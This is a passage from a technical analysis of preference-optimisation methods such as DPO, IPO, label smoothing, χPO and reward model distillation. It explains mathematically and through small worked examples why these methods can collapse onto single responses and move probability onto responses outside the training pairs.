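$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ is positive, the exponent on the reference policy is greater than one, and training sharpens the reference policy even among responses of equal quality. Suppose the reference policy gives one of two equally good responses twice as often as the other. Without the bias, the optimal policy keeps the odds at 2 to 1. With $\alpha=0.57$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 6.7 and the odds become about 104 to 1. DPO would have the same problem, because the comparisons it learns from already reflect the raters' taste. This would explain why a model loses variety that it had before training, which the case of equal rewards does not explain.

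Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and tested whether the response to which a base model (one with no fine-tuning) gave a higher probability also had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each give or take 0.07. The association is unlikely to be specific to one model, since it appeared in two from different developers. It is also very unlikely to be due to chance, since each estimate is eight or nine times its margin of error.

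Using 0.57 in the exponent is much harder to justify, because Zhang and colleagues describe the fit as using per-token log-likelihoods, while the formula for the optimum uses the log-probability of the whole response. For two responses of 200 tokens each, a coefficient of 0.57 on the per-token average equals a coefficient of 0.57/200, or about 0.003, on the total. At $\beta=0.1$ the exponent is then 1.03 instead of 6.7. When responses differ in length, a per-token bonus doesn't produce a fixed exponent.

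The effect can still matter. If the two 200-token responses differ by 0.5 in average log-likelihood, the bonus gives the more familiar one an advantage of 0.285 in reward, which multiplies its odds by about 17 at $\beta=0.1$. But the reference odds would already be $e^{100}$ to 1 in its favour, so the bonus would change them relatively little. The strong sharpening in the formula depends on a coefficient for the log-likelihood of whole responses, which the HelpSteer fit doesn't provide.

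Some of the estimated $\alpha$ probably reflects real quality that the correctness rating misses, rather than rater bias. One of two equally correct responses can be clearer, better organised or more relevant. Base models may well assign such text higher probability, and raters would then be right to score it higher. The formula also uses the same $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the raters' bias and the KL penalty, but in most preference training the penalty uses a fine-tuned model, which may assign high probability to different text.

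Zhang and colleagues draw further support from a prompting method, also called Verbalized Sampling, which asks a model for several responses along with their probabilities. They report that it raised diversity in creative writing to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of a direct request. This is good evidence that trained models keep some variety that ordinary prompts don't bring out. However, *No Single Best Model for Diversity (2026)* found that the original Verbalized Sampling prompt did no better than simply asking for all the answers. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, coverage with GPT-4o was 78% for the original prompt and 93% for the plain request. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 89% and 92%. A request for many answers would plausibly increase variety whatever had caused the collapse, so the increase is little evidence about whether raters' taste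 was the cause.

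## Preferences that look certain and margins that grow without limit

If every preference rate lies strictly between 0 and 1, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective gives each response some probability and depends on the reference policy. Neither is true when one response wins every comparison in the data. The DPO loss then has no finite minimiser, and raising the penalty strength $\beta$ doesn't create one. Such responses are common because many datasets have only one label per pair.

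### A response that always wins

Azar and colleagues made this argument in 2023. Suppose everyone prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, so that the true preference rate is 1. The Bradley–Terry model equates this rate with $\sigma(r(y_1)-r(y_2))$, and the logistic function approaches 1 only as its argument goes to infinity. The reward gap must therefore be infinite. The penalised optimum has odds of

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi^*(y_1)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}\,e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

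If the gap is infinite, the right-hand side is zero however large $\beta$ is, because dividing the gap by $\beta$ leaves it infinite. The KL penalty can't prevent this, because the penalty for never giving $y_2$ is finite and the infinite reward gap outweighs it.

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the scale on which DPO and RLHF measure preferences. They define a general objective in which the policy maximises the average of an increasing function $\Psi$ of the preference rate, minus the usual KL penalty. Under the Bradley–Terry model, setting $\Psi(q)=\log(q/(1-q))$, the log odds, gives the same optimum as DPO and RLHF. The log odds have no upper limit, and near certainty a small change in the preference rate changes them a lot. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log odds, and so does a rise from 99% to 99.33%. Distinguishing 99% from 99.33% would take thousands of labels on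 the same pair.

The difficulty comes from the logistic loss, not from anything peculiar to language models. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) restates a standard result for any function that predicts which response people prefer. The logistic loss is lowest when the prediction equals the log odds of the true preference rate, which are infinite when the rate is 0 or 1. Replacing the KL divergence doesn't help. Hu and colleagues show that with one label per pair, the minimisers of f-DPO losses don't depend on the reference policy at any $\beta$.

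### False certainty from few labels

A small set of labels is often unanimous, even though people rarely are. If 80% of people prefer one response, three labels on the pair all agree with probability $0.8^3+0.2^3$, or 52%. Five labels all agree 33% of the time, and ten labels 11%. A single label always makes the preference look certain, yet one time in five it favours the response that most people like less.

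Near-ties are less likely to produce unanimous labels, but the errors are worse when they do. People prefer the cat name "Ash" to "Smoke" by 52% to 48%, so three labels all match about a quarter of the time, and in 44% of those cases the label is "Smoke". DPO trained to completion on this pair alone would then never suggest "Ash", even though more people prefer it.

The loss has no minimum if the responses can be divided into two groups such that one group wins every comparison between them, even if no single response wins all its comparisons. Raising every reward in the winning group by the same amount always lowers the loss, because it improves the fit on comparisons between the groups and doesn't affect comparisons within either group.

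The three-response example shows how often this happens. People prefer $a$ to $b$ two to one, $b$ to $c$ three to one and $a$ to $c$ six to one. If one random person labels each pair, the possible outcomes are as follows.

| Labels | Probability | Policy that DPO approaches |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ wins both its comparisons | 57% | always $a$ |
| $b$ wins both | 25% | always $b$ |
| $c$ wins both | 4% | always $c$ |
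| The labels form a cycle | 14% | the reference policy |

In a cycle, each response wins once and loses once. The three margins must sum to zero around the cycle, so the loss is lowest when all three are zero. In the other six cases out of seven, DPO approaches a one-response policy at any $\beta$, and which response it is depends on which labellers happened to answer.

Fisch and colleagues prove a version of this result for larger datasets. Their first proposition is that, when pairs share neither responses nor parameters, every global minimiser of the DPO loss has an infinite margin on every training pair, for any $\beta>0$. This is because widening the margin on one pair lowers the loss on that pair without raising it on any other. They acknowledge that this set-up is simplistic, but argue that it is closer to practice than it looks, because policies can have billions of parameters, far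 more than the number of labelled pairs.

The proposition is about the odds within each pair. An infinite margin reduces the rejected response's probability to zero, but that probability need not go to the preferred response. For long answers, losing one exact string would hardly matter, since the model would almost never have repeated it. Damage to variety would come from generalisation, if a model that learns to avoid one rejected answer also learns to avoid others of the same kind.

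### Growth of the margin during training

A margin becomes infinite only after infinite training, so in practice its growth rate matters. We can calculate this rate exactly for two responses whose logits are free parameters. Let the probabilities of $y_w$ and $y_l$ be proportional to $e^{s_w}$ and $e^{s_l}$, where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the logits. The log odds are $s_w-s_l$, and the margin $m$ is the change in the log odds since the start of training.

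The loss on the pair is $\log(1+e^{-\beta m})$. Gradient descent raises $s_w$ at the rate $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ and lowers $s_l$ at the same rate. With $t$ as the learning rate times the number of steps, and with small steps, the margin therefore obeys

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=2\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)=\frac{2\beta}{1+e^{\beta m}}$$

Training starts at $m=0$. Multiplying both sides by $\beta(1+e^{\beta m})$ and integrating gives

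$$\beta m+e^{\beta m}=1+2\beta^2t$$

Once $\beta m$ is large, the exponential dominates the left-hand side, so

$$m\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\log(2\beta^2t)$$

The margin can grow without limit, but it grows more slowly as the policy fits the label better. The exact equation gives how much training it takes to shift the odds between the two responses by a given factor.

| $\beta$ | Training $t$ to shift the odds by 100 | Training $t$ to shift the odds by a million |
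|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52 | 218 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 2,012 |
| 1 | 52 | 500,006 |
| 2 | 1,251 | 125 billion |

Fisch and colleagues say that $\beta$ can slow the approach to the degenerate solution but cannot change where training ends up. The table supports this, although at a large $\beta$ such as 2, the slowdown is so severe that the pair would in practice never reach odds of a million to one. DPO's usual value of 0.1 offers little such protection, since shifting the odds by a factor of a million takes only about four times as much training as shifting them by a factor of 100. A smaller $\beta$ can also make training slower at first, because the gradient is proportional to $\beta$ when the margin is near zero.

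These times apply to plain gradient descent. Most practitioners use an optimiser such as Adam, which divides each update by a running average of the gradient's recent size. Its updates shrink less as the gradient fades, so margins can grow faster than logarithmically. In a language model, one update also changes the log-probability of a response through many parameters, so $t$ doesn't translate into a number of real training steps.

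### Extreme odds without certainty

Deleting unanimous pairs from the data would make the margin at the minimum finite, but it could still be very large. DPO raises the odds of people's preference to the power $1/\beta$ and multiplies the reference policy's odds by the result. At $\beta=0.1$, a 90% preference, with odds of 9 to 1, gives a multiplier of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion. Even if the reference policy gave the rejected response a thousand times as often as the preferred one, the trained policy would favour the preferred one by about 3.5 million to 1.

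The same exponent magnifies ordinary sampling error. Suppose the true rate of preference for the first response is 80% and ten people label the pair. The correct odds at $\beta=0.1$ are $4^{10}$, about a million to one. There is a 27% chance that exactly nine labels favour the first response, which makes the fitted odds more than 3,000 times too large. There is an 11% chance that all ten do, which makes the fitted odds infinite. These differences hardly matter in practice, because the model almost never gives the second response in any of the three cases.

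### The finite target of IPO

Azar and colleagues designed IPO to keep the KL penalty effective when preferences are certain. They set $\Psi(q)=q$, which bounds the reward, so the reward can outweigh the penalty at some values of $\beta$ but not all.

IPO doesn't need a separate reward model, because a squared loss on the margin has the same optimum. For each labelled pair, the loss is

$$\left(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

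where $m$ is the margin of the preferred response over the rejected one. If a share $p$ of the labels favours the first response, and $m$ now denotes the margin of the first over the second, the average loss on the pair is

$$p\left(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2+(1-p)\left(m+\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $m-(2p-1)/(2\beta)=0$, so the target is

$$m=\frac{2p-1}{2\beta}$$

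At $\beta=0.1$, IPO's target margin for a 60 to 40 preference is 1, which multiplies the reference odds by 2.7. For a certain preference, the target is 5, which multiplies them by 148. DPO would multiply them by 58 in the first case and without limit in the second. If the policy overshoots IPO's target, the loss rises again and training pulls the margin back.

In a two-response example by Azar and colleagues, everyone prefers the first response and the reference policy gives each response half of the time. IPO's optimal policy gives the first response with probability $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, which is 99.3% at $\beta=0.1$, 62% at $\beta=1$ and 51% at $\beta=10$. DPO's optimal policy gives the first response 100% of the time at all three values of $\beta$.

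IPO limits the effect of a misleading label but can't detect one. With the true rate of 52%, the odds of "Ash" over "Smoke" would be 1.2 to 1 at $\beta=0.1$. With a single label, they are 148 to 1 in favour of whichever name the labeller picked, and a user would see almost no difference between this policy and complete collapse. IPO needs a larger $\beta$ to preserve variety when trained on single labels. As $\beta$ falls towards zero, IPO also approaches a policy that gives only one response.

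Azar and colleagues' proof linking the squared loss to the bounded reward also requires the two responses in a pair to be independent draws from the same distribution. Pairs that compare a human-written answer with a model's answer don't meet this condition, though each pair still has a finite target.

### Simulations with three and four responses

Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO in simulations with no prompt and three possible responses. They gave the policy one free parameter per response and trained it for 18,000 steps with Adam, using a learning rate of 0.01 and nine comparisons per step. They repeated every run with ten random seeds.

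The main experiment used one label for each pair, with $a$ beating $b$, $b$ beating $c$ and $a$ beating $c$. DPO gave $a$ all the probability at every $\beta$ tested. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when $\beta$ was large. The variation between seeds was so small that the confidence intervals are hard to see on the plots.

IPO sets a target of $1/(2\beta)$ for each of the three margins, but they cannot all meet it because the margin of $a$ over $c$ must equal the sum of the other two. The squared loss is lowest when the two smaller margins are $1/(3\beta)$ and the larger one is $2/(3\beta)$. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ get probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. At $\beta=0.1$ they get 0.964, 0.034 and 0.001. Linked comparisons can therefore push a margin above IPO's target for a single pair.

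DPO's result also follows from its loss, so the simulation mainly adds evidence that an ordinary optimiser gets close to the limit in a feasible number of steps. It is weak evidence about language models, where responses share parameters and training is much shorter relative to the amount of data.

Azar and colleagues also tested a response, $c$, that never wins. They report that DPO reduced its probability to zero at every $\beta$, whereas IPO lowered it gradually as $\beta$ fell. They consider this case less disruptive than the first but much more common in real data, since many responses appear only once or twice. However, their listed dataset contains only one win for $a$ over $b$ and one for $b$ over $a$, so neither the DPO loss nor the IPO loss would change the probability of $c$. The reported result would make sense if $c$ had also lost at least one comparison. With an added win for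 $a$ over $c$, for example, the DPO optimum gives $c$ zero probability at any $\beta$, while IPO gives it 23% at $\beta=1$ with a uniform reference policy.

The last experiment uses four responses whose true preference rates include a cycle. The fourth response beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the other two 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that at $\beta=0.1$ IPO chose the fourth response and DPO chose the first. They attribute DPO's choice to the 99% rate, which has very large log odds.

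This explanation is doubtful if all pairs are equally frequent. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, each response's predicted win rates have the same total as its observed win rates, so the rewards rank responses by total win rate. The fourth response has a total of 2.25 and the first has 1.49, so the exact DPO optimum would also favour the fourth. Unequal sampling of the pairs or incomplete training might explain the reported difference, but this experiment supports IPO less strongly than the one with three labels.

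### Label smoothing

Another way to keep the margin finite is to treat every label as possibly wrong. Label smoothing assigns a small probability $\varepsilon$ to the reverse of each label, so the loss on a pair becomes

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

This has the same form as the loss for a pair that people prefer at rate $1-\varepsilon$. By the result that Wills and colleagues restate, it is lowest when $\beta m$ equals the log odds of that rate. For a certain label, the target is therefore

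$$m=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The target is finite for any positive $\varepsilon$, so the optimum depends on the reference policy again. But smoothing limits the predicted preference rate without changing the exponent $1/\beta$, so with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\beta=0.1$, a certain label again multiplies the reference odds by $9^{10}$. The following table compares the three losses at $\beta=0.1$ for two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy.

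| Share preferring the first response | Odds under DPO | DPO with $\varepsilon=0.1$ | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 58 | 25 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 1.0 million | 35,000 | 20 |
| 90% | 3.5 billion | 3.8 million | 55 |
| 100% | infinite | 3.5 billion | 148 |

For smoothing to match IPO's target when a preference is certain, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.38. That means assuming that 38% of labels are wrong, an estimate few people would choose. Smoothing therefore keeps margins finite, but at ordinary settings it does little to prevent the loss of variety.

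Limiting margins doesn't necessarily make the policy worse at telling good responses from bad ones. Wills and colleagues measure how often a policy raises the odds of the response people prefer, relative to the reference policy. This accuracy depends only on whether each margin has the right sign. A margin of 0.1 counts the same as a margin of 100, so further growth doesn't improve accuracy on that pair, although it can remove the less popular response. Wills and colleagues caution that the measure doesn't establish that the model's answers have improved.

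### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, are concerned that training can raise a policy's estimated reward while lowering its true quality, because the policy moves towards text that the comparisons hardly cover. They argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent this and propose chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO).

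χPO changes the quantity that stands in for the reward. Let $z=\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. DPO uses $\beta\log z$, and χPO uses

$$\beta(z+\log z)$$

The extra $z$ corresponds to adding a chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of $z$ over the policy's own responses, while the chi-squared divergence grows with the average of $z$ itself. If the reference policy gives a response once in a thousand times and the trained policy always gives it, the KL divergence is $\log 1000$, or about 6.9, and the chi-squared divergence, in the form Huang and colleagues use, is about 500.

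The added penalty mainly limits how much the probability of a rare response can increase. Suppose a response has a reference probability of 0.001 and a reward 1 higher than that of every alternative. At $\beta=0.1$, its probability is 96% under the KL-penalised optimum but just under 1% under the combined penalty, about nine times its reference probability, so the combined penalty does much less harm if the reward estimate is wrong.

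The penalty does less to preserve several responses that are already common. In the three-response example with a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.1$, DPO's optimum gives $b$ a probability of 0.1%. The combined penalty raises this to 1.7%, but $a$ still gets 98%. The extra term never becomes very large because no response can exceed three times its reference probability of one third.

The new term alone also doesn't keep margins finite when labels are certain. The preferred response's probability can't exceed one, so its $z$ has an upper limit, but $\log z$ for the rejected response can fall without limit. Huang and colleagues therefore clip the difference in implicit reward at $2R_{\max}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the assumed width of the range of true rewards. Once a pair reaches this value, widening the gap no longer improves the objective. The clip is loose when $\beta$ is small. With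 $R_{\max}=1$, $\beta=0.1$ and two equally common responses, a pair reaches it only when the odds favour the preferred response by about 66 million to 1.

Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data χPO needs depends on how well the comparisons cover the policy one hopes to match, rather than every policy the model could represent. The theorem is about reward, so it doesn't guarantee variety. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SquareχPO*, later replaced χPO's logistic loss with a squared loss on the predicted probability, to handle corrupted labels and protect labellers' privacy.

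### Early stopping and shared parameters

In practice, $\beta$ affects the result of DPO, though it would hardly do so if practitioners trained to completion on single labels. In *(N, K)-Puzzle*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-2-sized model (124 million parameters) to combine three or four numbers into a target value. They trained for two passes over 86,000 pairs, each with a correct solution as the preferred response and a failed attempt as the rejected one. On puzzles of a familiar kind, DPO needed a larger $\beta$ to remain stable and avoid overfitting. IPO was not sensitive to the values of $\beta$ they tried.

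This fits the view that $\beta$ controls how far a policy moves in a limited amount of training. The experiment measured the share of correct answers, not their variety, so it doesn't show that DPO collapsed. The apparent certainty of the labels was also justified, since every preferred response was correct and every rejected one had failed.

Hu and colleagues likewise attribute the continuing influence of the reference policy to early stopping, weight decay and other implicit limits on training. Weight decay can make the optimum finite even for a single label, because its penalty grows with the square of the parameters while the gain from widening the margin shrinks exponentially. At some point, widening the margin further would increase the penalty by more than it reduces the loss.

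Early stopping is a cruder limit because it ends training on every pair at once. Fisch and colleagues point out that some pairs approach a degenerate solution sooner than others, so stopping early enough to protect them leaves the rest underfitted. Their remedy is to train the policy to match a separate reward model with finite scores. In RLHF, an underfitted reward model restrains the policy in a similar way.

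Shared parameters also help by letting labels on different pairs offset one another. Suppose a thousand prompts each have one labelled pair, a direct answer and a cautious one, and the network can only learn a single margin for all of them. If 800 labels favour the direct answer, the loss is the same as for one pair with a thousand labels and a preference rate of 80%. The best margin is therefore finite, at $\frac{1}{\beta}\log 4$, even though each preference looks certain on its own because it has only one label.

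A large network can usually do better than this on the training data by learning details of individual pairs, and the longer it trains, the more pairs it can fit. Some evidence suggests that typical runs stop well before the network has fitted nearly all of them. Wills and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues, who found in 2024 that methods like DPO often improve preference accuracy only modestly. If margins had become very large on most of the pairs measured, nearly all of those pairs would be in the right order.

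Sharing also leaves the exponent $1/\beta$ unchanged. In the thousand-prompt example, the finite margin at $\beta=0.1$ still multiplies the odds of a direct answer by about a million, although a fifth of the labels favoured the cautious answer.

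## Probability that moves to responses outside the training pairs

The DPO loss depends only on margins, so it determines how the two responses in a pair share their probability but not how much probability they have in total. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this problem "likelihood underdetermination". A policy could therefore fit every label and still nearly always give a response that no labeller has seen.

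### Policies with the same loss

Fisch and colleagues' first corollary covers the same setting as their result on infinite margins, where each response has its own parameter and appears in only one pair. They show that, if the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, a policy is a global minimiser of the DPO loss if and only if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response a positive probability.

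One direction of the proof follows from the infinite margins, which reduce every rejected response's probability to zero. Conversely, any policy with $\pi(y_l)=0$ and $\pi(y_w)>0$ on every pair has infinite odds on each, and so the lowest possible loss. The condition holds whether a preferred response has a probability of one in a billion or 90%.

Suppose a model can suggest four cat names: "Ash", "Smoke", "Misty" and "Gregory". In the only training pair, someone preferred "Ash" to "Smoke". The table shows a reference policy and two policies that training might produce.

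| Name | Reference policy | "Ash" policy | "Gregory" policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 30% | 90% | 1% |
| Smoke | 30% | 0.09% | 0.001% |
| Misty | 39% | 9.81% | 1% |
| Gregory | 1% | 0.1% | 97.999% |

Both trained policies favour "Ash" over "Smoke" by 1,000 to 1, so both have a loss of 0.41 at $\beta=0.1$. Reducing the probability of "Smoke" to zero would bring both losses to zero. The KL penalty in RLHF would be larger for the "Gregory" policy, whose divergence from the reference policy is 4.4, than for the "Ash" policy, whose divergence is 0.85.

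The corollary identifies the minimisers but not which one training reaches. Under the assumption of one parameter per response, gradient descent would not produce the "Gregory" policy. Each step raises the logit of "Ash", lowers that of "Smoke" by the same amount and leaves the other two unchanged. By the time the odds reach 1,000 to 1, "Ash" has a probability of 96%, "Misty" 4% and "Gregory" 0.1%. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise notes that absent responses supply no preference signal, so DPO doesn't update the policy at them. Their probabilities then change only because all the probabilities must sum to one.

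Free parameters explain why probability can move to responses outside the training pairs, but something else must cause it to move. In a language model, the most likely cause is that different responses share parameters.

### A bag-of-words model

Fisch and colleagues study sharing in about the simplest model of text that has it. A bag-of-words model draws every word independently from one distribution, so a text's probability depends on how often each word occurs and not on the order. If $c_i(y)$ is the number of times word $i$ occurs in $y$, and $\theta_i$ is that word's parameter, a text of $n$ words has

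$$\log\pi(y)=\sum_i c_i(y)\,\theta_i-n\log\sum_j e^{\theta_j}$$

When the two responses in a pair have the same length, the last term cancels from their log odds, leaving $\sum_i\Delta_i\theta_i$, where $\Delta_i=c_i(y_w)-c_i(y_l)$ is the difference in how often the two responses use word $i$. Every gradient step therefore moves the parameters in the direction of $\Delta$. If the parameters start at zero, they always equal $\tau\Delta$, where $\tau$ grows as training continues.

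In one example, the preferred response is "Ash is a good name", the rejected one is "Ash is a dull name", and the vocabulary is just these six words. Training raises the parameter for "good", lowers the one for "dull" and leaves the other four at zero. This makes "good" more likely in every position, including those where the preferred response has "Ash" or "name".

| Margin | "Ash is a good name" | "Ash is a dull name" | "good" five times |
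|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 7,776 | 1 in 7,776 | 1 in 7,776 |
| 2 | 1 in 6,600 | 1 in 49,000 | 0.8% |
| 6 | 1 in 408,000 | 1 in 164 million | 40% |
| 10 | 1 in 554 million | 1 in 12 trillion | 88% |

At $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 10 lowers the loss only from 0.69 to 0.31, so the gradient still points towards a wider margin even after the model's output has become almost pure repetition. This is a kind of mode collapse in which probability concentrates on a text that appears in neither response of the training pair.

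Fisch and colleagues prove two general results about the model. The first is that gradient descent steadily lowers an upper bound on the probability of the preferred response. That does not mean the probability itself falls from the start. In the example, the bound begins at one, far above the true value, and the preferred sentence becomes slightly more likely before its probability collapses. The second result is that probability moves towards texts made only of the words with the largest $\Delta_i$. In log-probability, the lead of such a text over the preferred response is

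$$\tau\Big(n\max_i\Delta_i-\sum_i c_i(y_w)\,\Delta_i\Big)$$

The lead in the example is $4\tau$, because only one of the five words distinguishes the preferred response. If the two responses shared no words and neither repeated a word, the lead would be zero, and the model would spread its probability evenly over the 3,125 five-word texts that use only words from the preferred response. Pairs that differ in a single word produce the largest lead and are therefore the most harmful.

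Unlike this model, real language models condition each word on the prompt and the words before it, which matters a lot for the result. If a model had separate parameters for every context, the shared opening "Ash is a" would cancel from the odds, and training would make "good" more likely only after those words. The preferred sentence would become more likely without causing repetition. A real network is somewhere in between, because an update in one context also affects others, but much less uniformly than in a bag of words. The analysis also starts from equal probabilities for all words and trains on one pair. With many pairs, "good" would sometimes occur in the rejected response, and some of the updates would offset each other.

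The bag-of-words case is best read as a proof that shared parameters can move probability outside the training pairs, with the repeated words as an artefact of the model. In trained networks, too, the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses can fall, which is known as likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report it. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the two responses in a pair, found that it declined gradually during DPO training, and infers that irrelevant or inconsistent responses became more likely. The lost probability must have gone to other responses, but these could have been close paraphrases of the preferred one, since the two exact strings hold only a tiny share of the total to begin with.

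Moving probability outside the training pairs can be useful. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, construct a case in which the best response is missing from the data. Because responses share parameters, DPO can make that response more likely while lowering the probability of both responses in the training pairs. For instance, if people prefer 60-word summaries to 90-word ones, a policy with a parameter for length might move towards 30-word summaries that nobody has compared. This helps only if people prefer the even shorter summaries. However, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that the loss has no explicit gradient that raises the probability of good responses missing from the comparisons. Any such gain has to come from generalisation, which can't be checked against the data.

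### Comparisons that determine the whole policy

IPO's squared loss also controls only the odds between the two responses in a pair, as Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) point out in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*. Azar and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix, using an example with three responses, a uniform reference policy and comparisons between only the first two. Every policy with the right odds between those two minimises the loss, whatever probability it gives the third. If people prefer the first response to the second 60% of the time, the target odds at $\beta=0.1$ are 2.7 to 1. A policy with probabilities of 50%, 18% and 32% meets the target, and so does one that gives the third response 98.6% and splits the rest 2.7 to 1 between the first two.

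Azar and colleagues' theorem rules this out when the comparisons include exactly the responses to which the reference policy gives some probability. The IPO loss is then a sum of squares that links every response to every other. The only way to change the logits without changing the loss is to add the same constant to all of them, which doesn't alter the policy.

The minimum can be unique even if some responses are never compared with each other directly. With free parameters, IPO needs only a chain of comparisons connecting any response to any other. DPO also needs that no group of responses wins all its comparisons with the rest. Fisch and colleagues' separate pairs don't meet the condition for either method, because no chain leads from one pair to another.

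Under IPO, adding a comparison that favours a response can still reduce its odds over the response it beat. Suppose $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$, with one label each. At $\beta=0.1$ and with a uniform reference policy, IPO sets the odds of $a$ over $c$ at about 22,000 to 1. Adding a label in which $a$ beats $c$ reduces them to 786 to 1, because the new pair has its own, smaller target. Fisch and colleagues object that the extra label should increase confidence that $a$ is better than $c$. However, the smaller odds are hardly a drawback if the aim is to avoid collapse.

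Song and colleagues give a version of the coverage condition that also applies to approximate training. When training pairs are drawn from the reference policy, global coverage holds if, for some number $C$, no policy gives any response more than $C$ times its reference probability. They prove that DPO's shortfall on the penalised objective is then at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the implicit reward on responses from the reference policy. Without global coverage, a policy can have arbitrarily small error and still have infinite KL divergence from the reference policy.

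Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference policy gives probability to only two of them. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the implicit reward of each of those two is too low by 0.01. Both probabilities are then $e^{-0.1}$ times their correct values, which leaves 9.5% of the probability for the third response. The odds between the first two don't change, because the error is the same for both.

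*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) disputes the relevance of such examples. It proves that DPO training leaves a response's probability at zero if the response is absent from the data and has zero reference probability. It suggests that PPO's advantage on unfamiliar responses comes from its penalty for leaving the reference policy, rather than from a fault in DPO's loss. The two results are compatible, since one concerns which policies fit the data and the other concerns which policy training reaches. A language model gives nearly every string some probability, so neither zero-probability case applies literally. Global coverage then holds formally, but $C$ is at least $10^{20}$ if any response has a reference probability of $10^{-20}$, which makes the guarantee useless. Most long texts have far lower reference probabilities than that.

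Good coverage may not be enough if the policy can't represent the optimum. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses, unlimited data and exact optimisation. The policy in the example can't fit all the reward differences at once, so the result depends on how often each pair appears. Training produces the desired policy when many of the comparisons are between the first two responses, but it produces the opposite policy with other proportions. Song and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply to this example because it assumes that the policy can fit the rewards accurately.

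### Matching a reward model

Fisch and colleagues' main remedy is to bring back the explicit reward model that DPO removed. They first fit a reward model $r$ to the comparisons, then train the policy so that its implicit rewards differ by the same amounts. With $m$ as the margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$, the loss on a pair is

$$\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)-\beta m\big)^2$$

Reward model distillation sets the target margin to $(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta$, which is finite whenever the rewards are. IPO is the special case in which every labelled pair has the same target. A reward model that has learned from other pairs to distinguish near-ties from clear wins can instead assign a small difference to a near-tie and a large one to a clear win.

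Distillation keeps DPO's exponent $1/\beta$, so it can still target a very large change in the odds. A reward difference of 2 at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the reference odds by about 485 million.

Distillation also does not by itself fix the total probability of a pair, since its loss too depends on the policy only through the margin. Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation recovers the RLHF optimum if the reward is the true one and the training pairs cover all possible responses. They also analyse a single pair with the preferred response's probability held fixed, and show that the rejected response's optimal probability is then above zero. This keeps the odds between the two responses finite, but it does not rule out probability moving to responses outside the training pairs.

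Distillation has the advantage that its pairs need no labels. Engineers could improve coverage by sampling any number of new responses, scoring them with the reward model and adding them to the training set, although the scores may be unreliable for text unlike the labelled responses. The set-up that Fisch and colleagues call natural uses the original pairs both to train the reward model and to distil it, so coverage stays the same.

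### Penalties on the rest of the distribution

A second remedy adds the forward KL divergence to the loss, with a weight $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

Fisch and colleagues call this pessimistic DPO. Many reward functions fit the comparisons almost equally well, because the loss hardly falls once the rewards for the two responses are far apart. The extra term selects the reward function whose policy is closest to the reference policy. Computing the term requires samples only from the reference policy, so engineers can generate them before training starts.

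For a policy with one logit per response, the effect on leakage is easy to calculate. Setting the derivative of the combined loss to zero gives $\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for every response that appears in no pair. For a single labelled pair, the other two conditions are

$$\pi(y_w)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\sigma(-\beta m),\qquad \pi(y_l)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)-\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\sigma(-\beta m)$$

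The preferred response gains all the probability that the rejected one loses, so their combined probability stays the same. In the cat example, "Misty" stays at 39% and "Gregory" at 1%, while "Ash" and "Smoke" share the remaining 60%.

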